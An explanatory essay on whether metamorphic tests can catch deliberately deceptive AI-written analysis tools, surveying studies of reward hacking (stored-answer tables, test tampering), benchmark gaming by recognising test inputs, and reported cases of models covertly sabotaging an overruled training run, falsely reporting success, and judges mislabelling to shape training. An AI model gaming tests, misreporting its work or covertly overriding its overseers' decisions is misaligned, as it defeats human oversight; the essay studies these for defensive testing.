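# Can metamorphic tests catch an analysis tool built to deceive?

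## Testing a tool whose correct answers nobody knows

Metamorphic testing is a way to check a program when nobody knows what its correct output would be. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks that the outputs are related in the way they have to be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method, and testers have since applied it to compilers, search engines, embedded systems and machine-learning software.

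A newer use of metamorphic testing is to check tools that analyse AI models. Such a tool reports something about a model, such as which internal units drive an output or whether the model has a hidden behaviour. AI systems can now write these tools. Someone who wants to rely on one usually has no independent way to know the right answers. They may also have reason to distrust the AI system that wrote it (the author, from here on), because its aims might favour a wrong report. A misreport is an output that is wrong about the model, whether by mistake or by design. Metamorphic testing was developed to deal with unknown answers. It is harder to say whether it also helps against an untrustworthy author, because its inventors did not have one in mind.

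### The oracle problem

Every test needs some way of deciding whether an output is right. Testers call this an oracle, and it is usually a list of expected answers. The oracle problem is the lack of any practical oracle. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a program that computes sines. The program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and few people could say offhand whether that is correct. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12, about −8.858, and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing sin(12).

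*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function over two or more inputs and their outputs, meaning one that follows logically from the function itself. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x is a metamorphic relation of the sine function. If the source input is 12, the follow-up input is π − 12. A relation can also be an inequality, such as the rule that a web search for two keywords should return no more results than a search for one of them alone.

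Researchers have found serious faults using very simple relations. One group took C programs, deleted statements that never ran on a given input, and checked that the compiled program still behaved the same on that input. According to the 2018 review, this exposed over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two of the most heavily used compilers.

### Four relations for a scoring tool

Consider a small neural network with one output and one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds a bias, and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. This rule is called ReLU, and the number that the unit passes on is its activation. The network multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight, sums the products, and adds an output bias c:

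f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The analysis tool takes the network and an input and returns a score for every hidden unit's share in the output. One existing score of this kind is conductance, which measures how much of a prediction's attribution flows through a hidden unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed it in *How Important Is a Neuron?* and tried it on an image classifier and a network that rates the sentiment of reviews.

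With a single hidden layer, a unit's share of the output has an obvious formula, its outgoing weight times its activation, so this example does have an oracle. That makes it useful for studying tests, because we can see which wrong tools pass them. In a deep network, a unit's effect passes through later layers and mixes with the effects of other units. Different methods divide the credit differently, and there is no oracle to check them against.

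Four relations hold for the correct scores:

1. Renumbering: if the hidden units change places, the scores change places with them and are otherwise the same.
2. Zero: a unit with an activation of zero gets a score of zero.
3. Rescaling: multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant, changes no score.
4. Sum: the scores add up to the output minus the output bias.

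The renumbering and rescaling relations come from symmetries of the network, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out the algebra. Renumbering the units doesn't change the output because the output is a sum over units, and the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. For rescaling, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) whenever α is positive, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and its outgoing weight by 1/α cancels out. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the same rescaling for any hidden neuron in a larger network, where all of the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by α. Renumbering and rescaling both leave a unit's contribution unchanged, so its share must stay the same. The zero and sum relations follow from the meaning of "share", since an inactive unit contributes nothing and the shares must add up to everything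 except the output bias.

Strictly, the zero and sum relations are not metamorphic, because each concerns a single run. Chen and colleagues make this point in their 2018 review, using the rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 as an example. The same test program can check both kinds of rule, so this section calls all four "relations".

Here is a network with three hidden units, an output bias of 0.5, and the input (2, 1):

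| Unit | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The output is 6 + 0 − 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the scores add up to 3, as the sum relation requires.

### One test run, step by step

Checking relations by hand on one network after another would be slow, but property-based testing automates the work. The tester writes a property that should always hold and a generator, a small program that produces random inputs of the right kind. A test library then checks the property on many of these inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described such a library for the programming language Haskell. By default it runs 100 random cases, starting with small ones, and prints a counterexample if it finds one. In one example, they tested the false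 law that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the original order. The library found a counterexample on the first try, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

Metamorphic relations fit this scheme well. The generator supplies source inputs, and the relation determines how to build the follow-up inputs and how to check the outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that this saves effort because a tester can state a relation once and use it to check any number of generated tests.

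Suppose the scoring tool's author accidentally left out the hidden bias, so the tool computes aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x). A run might go like this.

1. The generator draws a network and an input. Say it happens to draw the network above and the input (2, 1).
2. The test program runs the tool, which returns the scores 9, 0 and −2. Nothing about these numbers looks wrong.
3. The test program exchanges units 1 and 3 and runs the tool again. The scores come back as −2, 0 and 9, so the renumbering relation holds.
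4. It multiplies unit 1's incoming weights and bias by 4, giving (4, 4) and −4, and divides the outgoing weight by 4, giving 0.75. The tool returns 9, 0 and −2 as before, so the rescaling relation holds.
5. Unit 2 is inactive and has a score of zero, so the zero relation holds.
6. The scores add up to 7. The output minus its bias is 3. The sum relation fails, and the test program prints the network and the input as a counterexample.

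Three of the four relations held on this draw despite the fault. The renumbering and rescaling relations would hold on any draw, because forgetting a bias does not affect the order of the units or the cancellation of the scaling factor. The zero relation held only because of the input drawn. It fails at (0.5, 0.25), where unit 1 is inactive because 0.75 − 1 is negative, but the faulty tool gives it a score of 2.25.

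How much a test checks therefore depends heavily on which inputs the generator draws. Claessen and Hughes describe a test that was less thorough than it looked. They checked a function that inserts a number into a sorted list and got 100 passes, but 43 of the 100 lists were empty. The test kept only sorted lists, and random lists are rarely sorted unless they are very short, so it discarded most of the long ones.

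### Why passing is not proof

If the relation is necessary and the test program is sound, a single violation beyond rounding error shows that the tool is wrong. Passing supports a much weaker conclusion, for two reasons.

A program can pass a metamorphic test and still be wrong, for two reasons. First, the tester has tried only some inputs, and the relation may fail on others, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2018 review. Second, a relation that every correct program must satisfy may also hold for many incorrect ones, even on every input. A program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x but is useless as a sine program, and some wrong scoring tools satisfy all four relations above. Adding relations rules out some wrong programs, but seldom all of them. Chen and colleagues think it almost impossible to collect every necessary property of a realistic function, and point out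 that even the complete set might not amount to an oracle.

A violated relation proves a fault only if the relation is necessary, meaning that every correct program satisfies it. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, with relations such as "a paraphrase of the input should not change the output". When they examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. The rest included cases where the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. The relations for the scoring tool follow from algebra, so a correct tool always satisfies them. This is an advantage of testing analysis tools over testing language models directly, but it shrinks as the question the tool is used to answer becomes vaguer. Exact relations exist for a tool that identifies which unit contributed 6, but few could be deduced for one that judges whether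 a model has a hidden aim.

### Metamorphic tests of explanation tools

Researchers have tested explanation tools this way for years, often without using the name. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) starts from models whose output does not change under some symmetry of the input. If the symmetry moves the input, a map of the input's important parts should move with it, and the paper measures how far various methods depart from this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a test closer to the rescaling relation, in which the tester shifts all the inputs by a fixed amount and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The model's behaviour does not change, so any change in the explanation is a defect.

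Other tests require the explanation to change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. An explanation that looks much the same afterwards cannot have depended on what the model learned. Two established methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes the check as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a statistical test, in which findings on the trained network must stand out from those the same method produces on a randomised copy. When applied to probing, a technique for finding information in a network's internal activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the reported effects.

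Some tests must require the output to change, because stability is easy to fake. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that an "explainer" that draws one random list of scores and returns it for every model and every input satisfies three of the paper's four axioms. Those three all require some form of stability. The randomised-weights check would expose this explainer immediately, because its scores would not change.

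In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb compared explanations across many models of the same data. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that are about equally accurate but may reach their predictions in different ways. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on the quality of red wines. From each set they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They then tested SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools that score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. LIME fits a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour near one input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.

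| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models that share a top feature respond to a change in it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
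| Changing a feature with a near-zero score has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two scores stand in the same ratio as the effects of changing those features | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The percentages are rates of violation. Both tools usually ranked the most and least important features correctly, but both were poor at measuring how much more one feature mattered than another. The relation about differing top features gave the oddest result. Under SHAP, 10 to 12% of model pairs had different top features, and in most of those pairs the models' behaviour did not confirm the difference. Under LIME, only 3% of pairs differed for houses and almost none for wines, where LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models. Counted over all pairs, LIME had a perfect score on this relation for wines because there was almost nothing to check. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether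 one feature really dominates in all these models or LIME smooths out the differences.

The researchers do not conclude that an explainer is broken every time it violates a relation. This seems right, because the relations are reasonable expectations about explanations, not deductions from a definition. A feature with a low score may still matter in combination with another, and shifting one feature alone can create an input unlike any real house or wine. The study used only 50 test inputs for each dataset and no large neural networks. The comparison across models may be the most useful part for someone testing an analysis tool, since a tool that gives nearly the same report on every model can look very consistent.

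### Three kinds of author

The wrong outputs in all of this work are accidents. Nobody thinks LIME's developers meant it to name the same feature for every wine model. When an AI writes the tool, a tester has to consider at least three possibilities, and passing the same test provides different evidence under each.

An author who makes honest mistakes wants the tool to work, so its faults come from slips and misunderstandings and have no particular connection with the tests. Software testing developed mostly with this kind of author in mind. In their 1998 report, Chen and colleagues advise testers to build new tests from the errors "usually associated with" the kind of program being tested. One of their examples is a search through a sorted list in which the programmer has typed "mid+2" for "mid+1". The program finds the number 25 correctly, but searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, both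 fail. The advice works because programmers make recognisable mistakes, which tend to spoil many outputs. QuickCheck also relies on trusting the programmer. Claessen and Hughes report that programmers normally write the properties in the same module as the code they test. Security testing does assume an enemy, but mostly one outside the program who feeds bad inputs to code written in good faith.

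Researchers usually measure how well metamorphic testing works by seeding faults into a correct program, which gives a set of altered copies called mutants, and counting how many of them the relations expose. In one experiment described in the 2018 review, three to six diverse relations per program, on average, revealed at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle would have revealed. That is impressive for honest mistakes, but nobody had designed the mutants to satisfy the relations, so the figure can't be applied to a tool whose author wrote it with the relations in mind.

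Training may dispose an AI system to write whatever code passes the tests, without disposing it to deceive anyone about a particular model. Such a system may take a shortcut if that is easier than the right computation, as AI coding systems sometimes have. Its tool will probably satisfy the relations it was tested on, and the errors will collect in cases the tests don't cover. These errors may be large, but they aren't aimed at any particular model, so a new relation or an unusual network has a fair chance of exposing them.

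The tool's author may instead want particular misreports. Suppose it wants the tool to hide one unit's role in one model, the target that the tester cares about. The author then has every reason to make the tool accurate everywhere else so that it passes the tests, and a thousand passes on small random networks may be little evidence that the report on the target is correct. Relations still have some value here, because a false score must fit with the other scores. If the tool lowers one unit's score, the sum relation forces it to raise others. But the tester can no longer assume that errors are common, or that they are unrelated to the tests.

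Who writes the relations also begins to matter. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies and found a growing body of work in which language models propose relations, construct the follow-up inputs and write the test code. This saves labour when the model is honest, but it would also let a model with a misreport to hide choose which properties to leave unchecked.

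## What AI authors do with tests they can see

If a tester shows an AI author the four relations for the scoring tool and asks for a tool that satisfies them, the tester will very probably get one, whether the author is honest, has learned only to pass tests, or means to deceive. Researchers have good measurements of how often AI systems write code that passes visible tests but fails elsewhere. They know much less about deliberate misreporting, and most of the evidence comes from staged scenarios.

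### Goodhart's law, with and without intent

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and pick out the sentences supporting the answer. The leaderboard ranked systems by how closely their answers and sentences matched those that people had chosen. Schuff's group had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, and compared the ratings with the leaderboard score over successive twelve-month windows. The correlation was moderately positive at first, then declined, and became negative for some ratings. Ten systems with five raters each is weak evidence for a trend, but the group plausibly suggests that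 as more teams built systems to raise the score, the newer systems stopped resembling those for which the score had tracked quality.

Selection alone can produce tools that pass the visible tests but are wrong. For example, if 10 of 100 drafts of a scoring tool are correct, and a wrong draft satisfies the visible relations one time in five, then 28 drafts pass, and 10 of those, or 36%, are correct. If the author then revises each failing draft until it passes, and the revisions repair only what the relations check, all 100 drafts pass but only 10% are correct. A pass is now much weaker evidence that a draft is correct, even though the relations are the same and nobody has lied. Real revisions also fix some other faults, so the loss would be smaller in practice. A tester who asks for several drafts and keeps the one with the fewest violations is selecting in the same way.

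Deliberate exploitation requires an author that works out how the score is computed and writes something to raise it without doing the task. Machine-learning researchers often use the term "reward hacking" for both deliberate exploitation and selection, but the two call for different precautions. Selection leaves faults that nobody planned, and a new metamorphic relation may well expose them. An author that plans a fault may choose one it expects new relations to miss as well.

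### SpecBench: passing the parts and failing the whole

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of software written by coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code on their own. The agents were given 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, an agent received a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature. An average of 93 more tests per task, hidden from the agent, checked the same features in combination. For example, the visible tests in the database task checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query.

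The hidden tests added no new requirements. The specification told the agent that people would use the features together, and for every task the researchers had a reference program that passed both sets. They then took the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that does what the specification asks has a gap of zero. Across about 2,000 runs, every kind of agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for better versions. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the most capable had a gap.

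The gap also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (their abstract gives 28). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so the line count predicts little about any single task. Their explanation is that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features. This is mildly good news for analysis tools, because a tool that scores the units of one layer needs less code than anything in the benchmark, though one that analyses a whole large model might not.

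Most of the failures were unintentional. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say that this design was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare.

The most striking exploit occurred when OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it also wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The researchers' search procedure selected versions by their score on the visible tests, so it kept the table and dropped the compiler.

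A table of stored answers would not pass the property-based tests of the previous section, because the generator draws new networks on every run. The AI author would have to write a program that satisfies the relation on inputs the author has not seen. Drawing new networks is an advantage over the fixed examples in SpecBench, and it probably makes the crudest exploits useless. It helps less with the more common failure, in which a program handles cases that resemble the tests and breaks on the rest.

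Showing the agent more tests did not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks.

SpecBench also ran its hidden tests on a compiler that Opus 4.6 had written outside the benchmark, under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed every test in a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On the SpecBench task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and almost all the difference came from invalid programs. For example, it compiled a program that defines the same variable twice, which a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed the fault. An analysis tool can fail in the same way, for example by returning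 confident scores for a kind of layer it does not support, so a tester should include some models that the tool ought to reject.

An earlier study by the same group, printed as an appendix, examined what happens when agents keep optimising. Three models from late 2025 tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of one isolated piece of code, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with that piece inside it. In 73.8% of cases the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. The researchers also had the model review its own work for signs of gaming, but this was not much of a safeguard. When they triggered the review after each improvement in the visible score, the rate of false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1%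 on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of problems.

### Failing a hidden test is not proof of gaming

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but it can include failures that aren't reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, point out that ordinary mistakes and incomplete generalisation also produce programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. When they looked for cheating on standard coding problems, they counted a program as cheating only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. A second AI model made these judgements, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (a Cohen's κ of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

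A scoring tool that fails a held-out relation is wrong whatever the reason, so whether the author intended the failure hardly matters for a decision about that one tool. Intent does matter for judging the author. Treating every such failure as a sign of bad intent will lead a tester to suspect honest authors who write long programs, but a tester who assumes every failure is a mistake may ask a dishonest author to repair the tool.

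Khalifa and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by building a task in which cheating is easy to identify. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one containing the solution and the other the test. If the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong, the model has tampered with something. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the test and withheld the true result.

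The researchers trained eight small open models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Two of the eight learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero.

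The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of test-passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for one model. The fine-tuned models had overridden the test in the arithmetic task, but here they wrote the expected answers into the code, so they had carried over a tendency to exploit tests rather than one particular trick.

These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people would ask to write an analysis tool, and developers may filter their data better than this. Still, a tester seldom knows what was in an AI author's training data, and one contaminated example in eighty was enough here. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the test files read-only and watching for changes to them, which takes a tester almost no effort. They also distinguish what they studied from scheming, which means pursuing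 a hidden aim while behaving so as to pass checks. Their models had a badly specified reward but no hidden aim, and the researchers leave open whether the same contamination would also encourage scheming.

### A score that rose while the explanations stayed the same

An older result concerns tests of explanations. ERASER is a benchmark for methods that explain a text classifier by highlighting the words that mattered. It scores the highlighting by giving the classifier altered texts. If x is the original text, e the highlighted words and f the classifier's confidence in its original answer, then

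comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

The reasoning is that removing the important words should lower the confidence, and keeping only those words should maintain it. If a film review is rated positive with confidence 0.7, and the confidence falls to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that they could raise these scores without improving anything. On film reviews, one highlighting method's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the highlighted words and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for words highlighted at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the original score of any real method in the comparison. A text with words missing doesn't look like an ordinary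 text, so a system can recognise it and behave differently, as some diesel cars did when they detected an emissions test. The score then reflects behaviour that occurs only during testing.

The experiment used small language models of a kind now long superseded. Before it appeared, researchers had already proposed a repair: train on texts with missing words so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. A second benchmark, EVAL-X, used a separate judge model trained in this way, but Hsia and colleagues obtained high scores on it too with highlights that merely encoded the answer. More recent checks, such as the comparison with a randomised network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, address a different question and work well when the method under test is honest. But trained and random weights usually have different statistics, so a dishonest tool could detect which network it had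 been given.

Some of the scoring tool's relations are easier to recognize as tests than others. Renumbering the units of a real network gives another network that looks just as ordinary, but a three-unit network with random weights looks nothing like a target with billions of weights. It is harder to say whether realistic test models can escape detection.

### Looking for sabotage of safety research

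None of the work described so far depends on a model with the goal of producing a false result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has looked for such models directly by studying whether an AI system working inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. Writing an analysis tool is an example of such research.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the first round, which covered Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers found no sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with research they described as concerning, but a refusal, unlike sabotage, is visible to the person who asked.

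In UK AISI's larger follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four Claude models worked through 297 scenarios, each a complete research task with no human stepping in. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the results might threaten the model's own continued operation. AI graders read the transcripts, and people reviewed what the graders flagged. Again there was no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused.

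In a later, less natural test, the testers had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and gave this to the tested model as its own work so far. The tested model could then expose the sabotage or continue it.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview did continue, and the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. The set-up is artificial, but something like it could happen when one AI system takes over a half-finished analysis tool from another. A tester who gives the code to a second model for review also relies on that model to report what it finds.

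UK AISI is cautious about its negative results. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test. The scenarios also cover only some of the ways to do harm. After the first round, AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, which AISI's methods might miss. That limitation is especially relevant here because an author with a hidden aim would have most reason to act in the one case where the tester cannot check the answer.

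### When the model objects to the work

Anthropic and its collaborators took the opposite approach and searched for scenarios in which models misbehave (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 13 July 2026). An AI auditor played the people and computer systems around the tested model, and the researchers revised the scenarios until something interesting happened.

One scenario put the tested model in charge of a training run at an AI company. The run was supposed to remove certain internal representations from another model, including some connected with introspection. In the backstory, the tested model had objected that this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw consent, and its manager had overruled it. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the run to leave the other model unchanged. The logs looked normal, and Gemini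 reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the manager asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings.

The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the run without permission 13 times, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 11 times, but both told the team.

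Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. They developed the scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so another model might misbehave in a version that nobody tried. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the Wilson intervals they use, a model with no covert acts in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, and this difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

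The sabotage left evidence, because measurements of the targeted representations barely changed, as one would expect if nothing had been removed. A test requiring those measurements to change would have caught it, just as randomising a model's weights exposes an explanation that ignores the model. The manager in the scenario relied on the success message instead.

### Judges who changed their labels

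In the study's other experiment, the AI's role was closer to that of an analysis tool, because its whole job was to report on another model. The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. An AI judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no in every case, even where the refusal was admirable.

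In the standard version of the prompt, the judge was also told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, so an accurate label would help to train the refusals away. Another version left this consequence out. Each figure below is the share of wrong labels over 90 calls.

| Judge | Accurate label discourages refusal | No consequence stated |
|---|---|---|
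| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

In a third version, the "compliant" label would count as a negative example, and error rates fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. In some reasoning transcripts, the judge acknowledged that the model had refused, considered how the label would affect training, and gave the wrong label anyway.

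This is a metamorphic test, although Lynch and colleagues do not call it one. The source input is a transcript with one stated consequence, the follow-up input is the same transcript with a different one, and the relation is that the label must not change. Like other metamorphic tests, it did not need an oracle to expose a biased reporter. The researchers concede that people could reasonably dispute the correct label for a few of the transcripts, but whichever label is correct, it should not depend on the stated consequence.

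A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Many of the remaining answers were refusals to label, which a tester can at least see. When the researchers kept the looser definition but explicitly allowed declining, the judges mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%.

Models from other companies were much less affected, with error rates of 1 to 14% under the standard consequence. This doesn't show that they are safer authors, because in all the transcripts a Claude model defended values that Claude models tend to hold, and nobody searched as hard for a case that would affect the other models.

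### Willingness and ability

A tester can assume that an AI author will fit its code to the tests it sees. The SpecBench results show that this is normal for large programs, and it requires no bad intent. It is much less certain that the author would knowingly write a tool that misreports. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of spontaneous sabotage was zero. In scenarios built around something the model objected to, one model out of twelve covertly sabotaged the work in more than half its runs, and several usually reliable judges gave labels that they had reason to know were wrong.

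On this evidence, willingness depends heavily on what the author thinks the result will be used for. This is a problem for analysis tools because people use reports about AI models to decide whether to retrain, restrict or release them, and those are the kinds of consequence that influenced the judges. A tester can leave the purpose out of the request, or ask for the tool under two different stated purposes and compare the results. Either precaution can fail, because a model may guess the purpose from file names or the task itself.

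AISI measured only what models chose to do, and a model that never sabotages anything may still be capable of it. The evidence of ability is fairly strong. Coding agents satisfy almost any visible test. Recognising test inputs can also be easy. In the ERASER experiment, a small language model told altered texts from ordinary ones with 78 to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on the dataset and the highlighting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a gap in an unfamiliar training system and produced normal-looking records, though in one run a byte-by-byte comparison of files caught it.

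None of these studies asked a model to write an analysis tool that satisfies a full set of relations but misreports on a single target. That may be harder than anything described here, because the false scores have to be consistent with one another. But nobody has measured whether models can do it, and these results cover only models available by July 2026. It is safer to design the tests for an author that can, and to use the evidence about willingness to decide how much effort to spend on a particular tool. A tool that counts a model's parameters gives its author little to object to. A tool that checks for a hidden aim deserves far more suspicion, even if its author has never been caught misreporting anything, because developers will use the result to decide whether to retrain the model.

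## Wrong tools that satisfy every relation

An author that fits its tool to the visible relations can misreport only as far as those relations allow. A set of relations admits every function that satisfies all of them on every input. If the relations are necessary, the correct function is among these, but usually so are many incorrect ones.

### How many functions behave like a sine?

Any program that computes sin x and then applies another function to the result, such as squaring it or multiplying it by 7, satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, because equal sines give equal outputs. So does (x − π/2)², which is not a function of sin x. Adding the relation sin(x + 2π) = sin x rules out (x − π/2)² but none of the others. These two relations connect any two angles that have the same sine, so a program satisfies both exactly when its output depends only on sin x.

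Adding more relations helps less than one might expect. The sine function also satisfies sin(−x) = −sin x and sin² x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, but a program that mistakenly computes sin 3x satisfies all four rules. For an input of 12, it returns about −0.99 instead of about −0.54. Checking one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, catches this program because it returns sin(3π/2) = −1, but the same check misses a program that computes sin 5x, which also returns 1 at π/2.

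*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) defines a false negative as a wrong output that still satisfies the relation, and regards false negatives as inevitable. Its software searches automatically for relations that raise no false alarms and expose many mutants (versions of the program with seeded faults). For a Java sine function, the relations it found exposed 60% of the mutants on average. That average counts a relation as zero if later checks showed that it raised false alarms, so the valid relations averaged more than 60%.

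### Five wrong scoring tools

This example uses a network of the same kind as before, but with four hidden units. Their activations are 1, 3, 2 and 0, and their outgoing weights are 5, −1, 0.5 and 2. The correct scores are therefore (5, −3, 1, 0), which add up to 3. The five tools below get them wrong.

| What the tool does | Scores | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Reports absolute values | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Sum |
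| Gives the whole total to the first active unit | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Renumbering |
| Splits the total equally among all units | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Zero |
| Splits the total in proportion to activation | 0.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | Rescaling |
| Splits the total equally among active units | 1, 1, 1, 0 | None |

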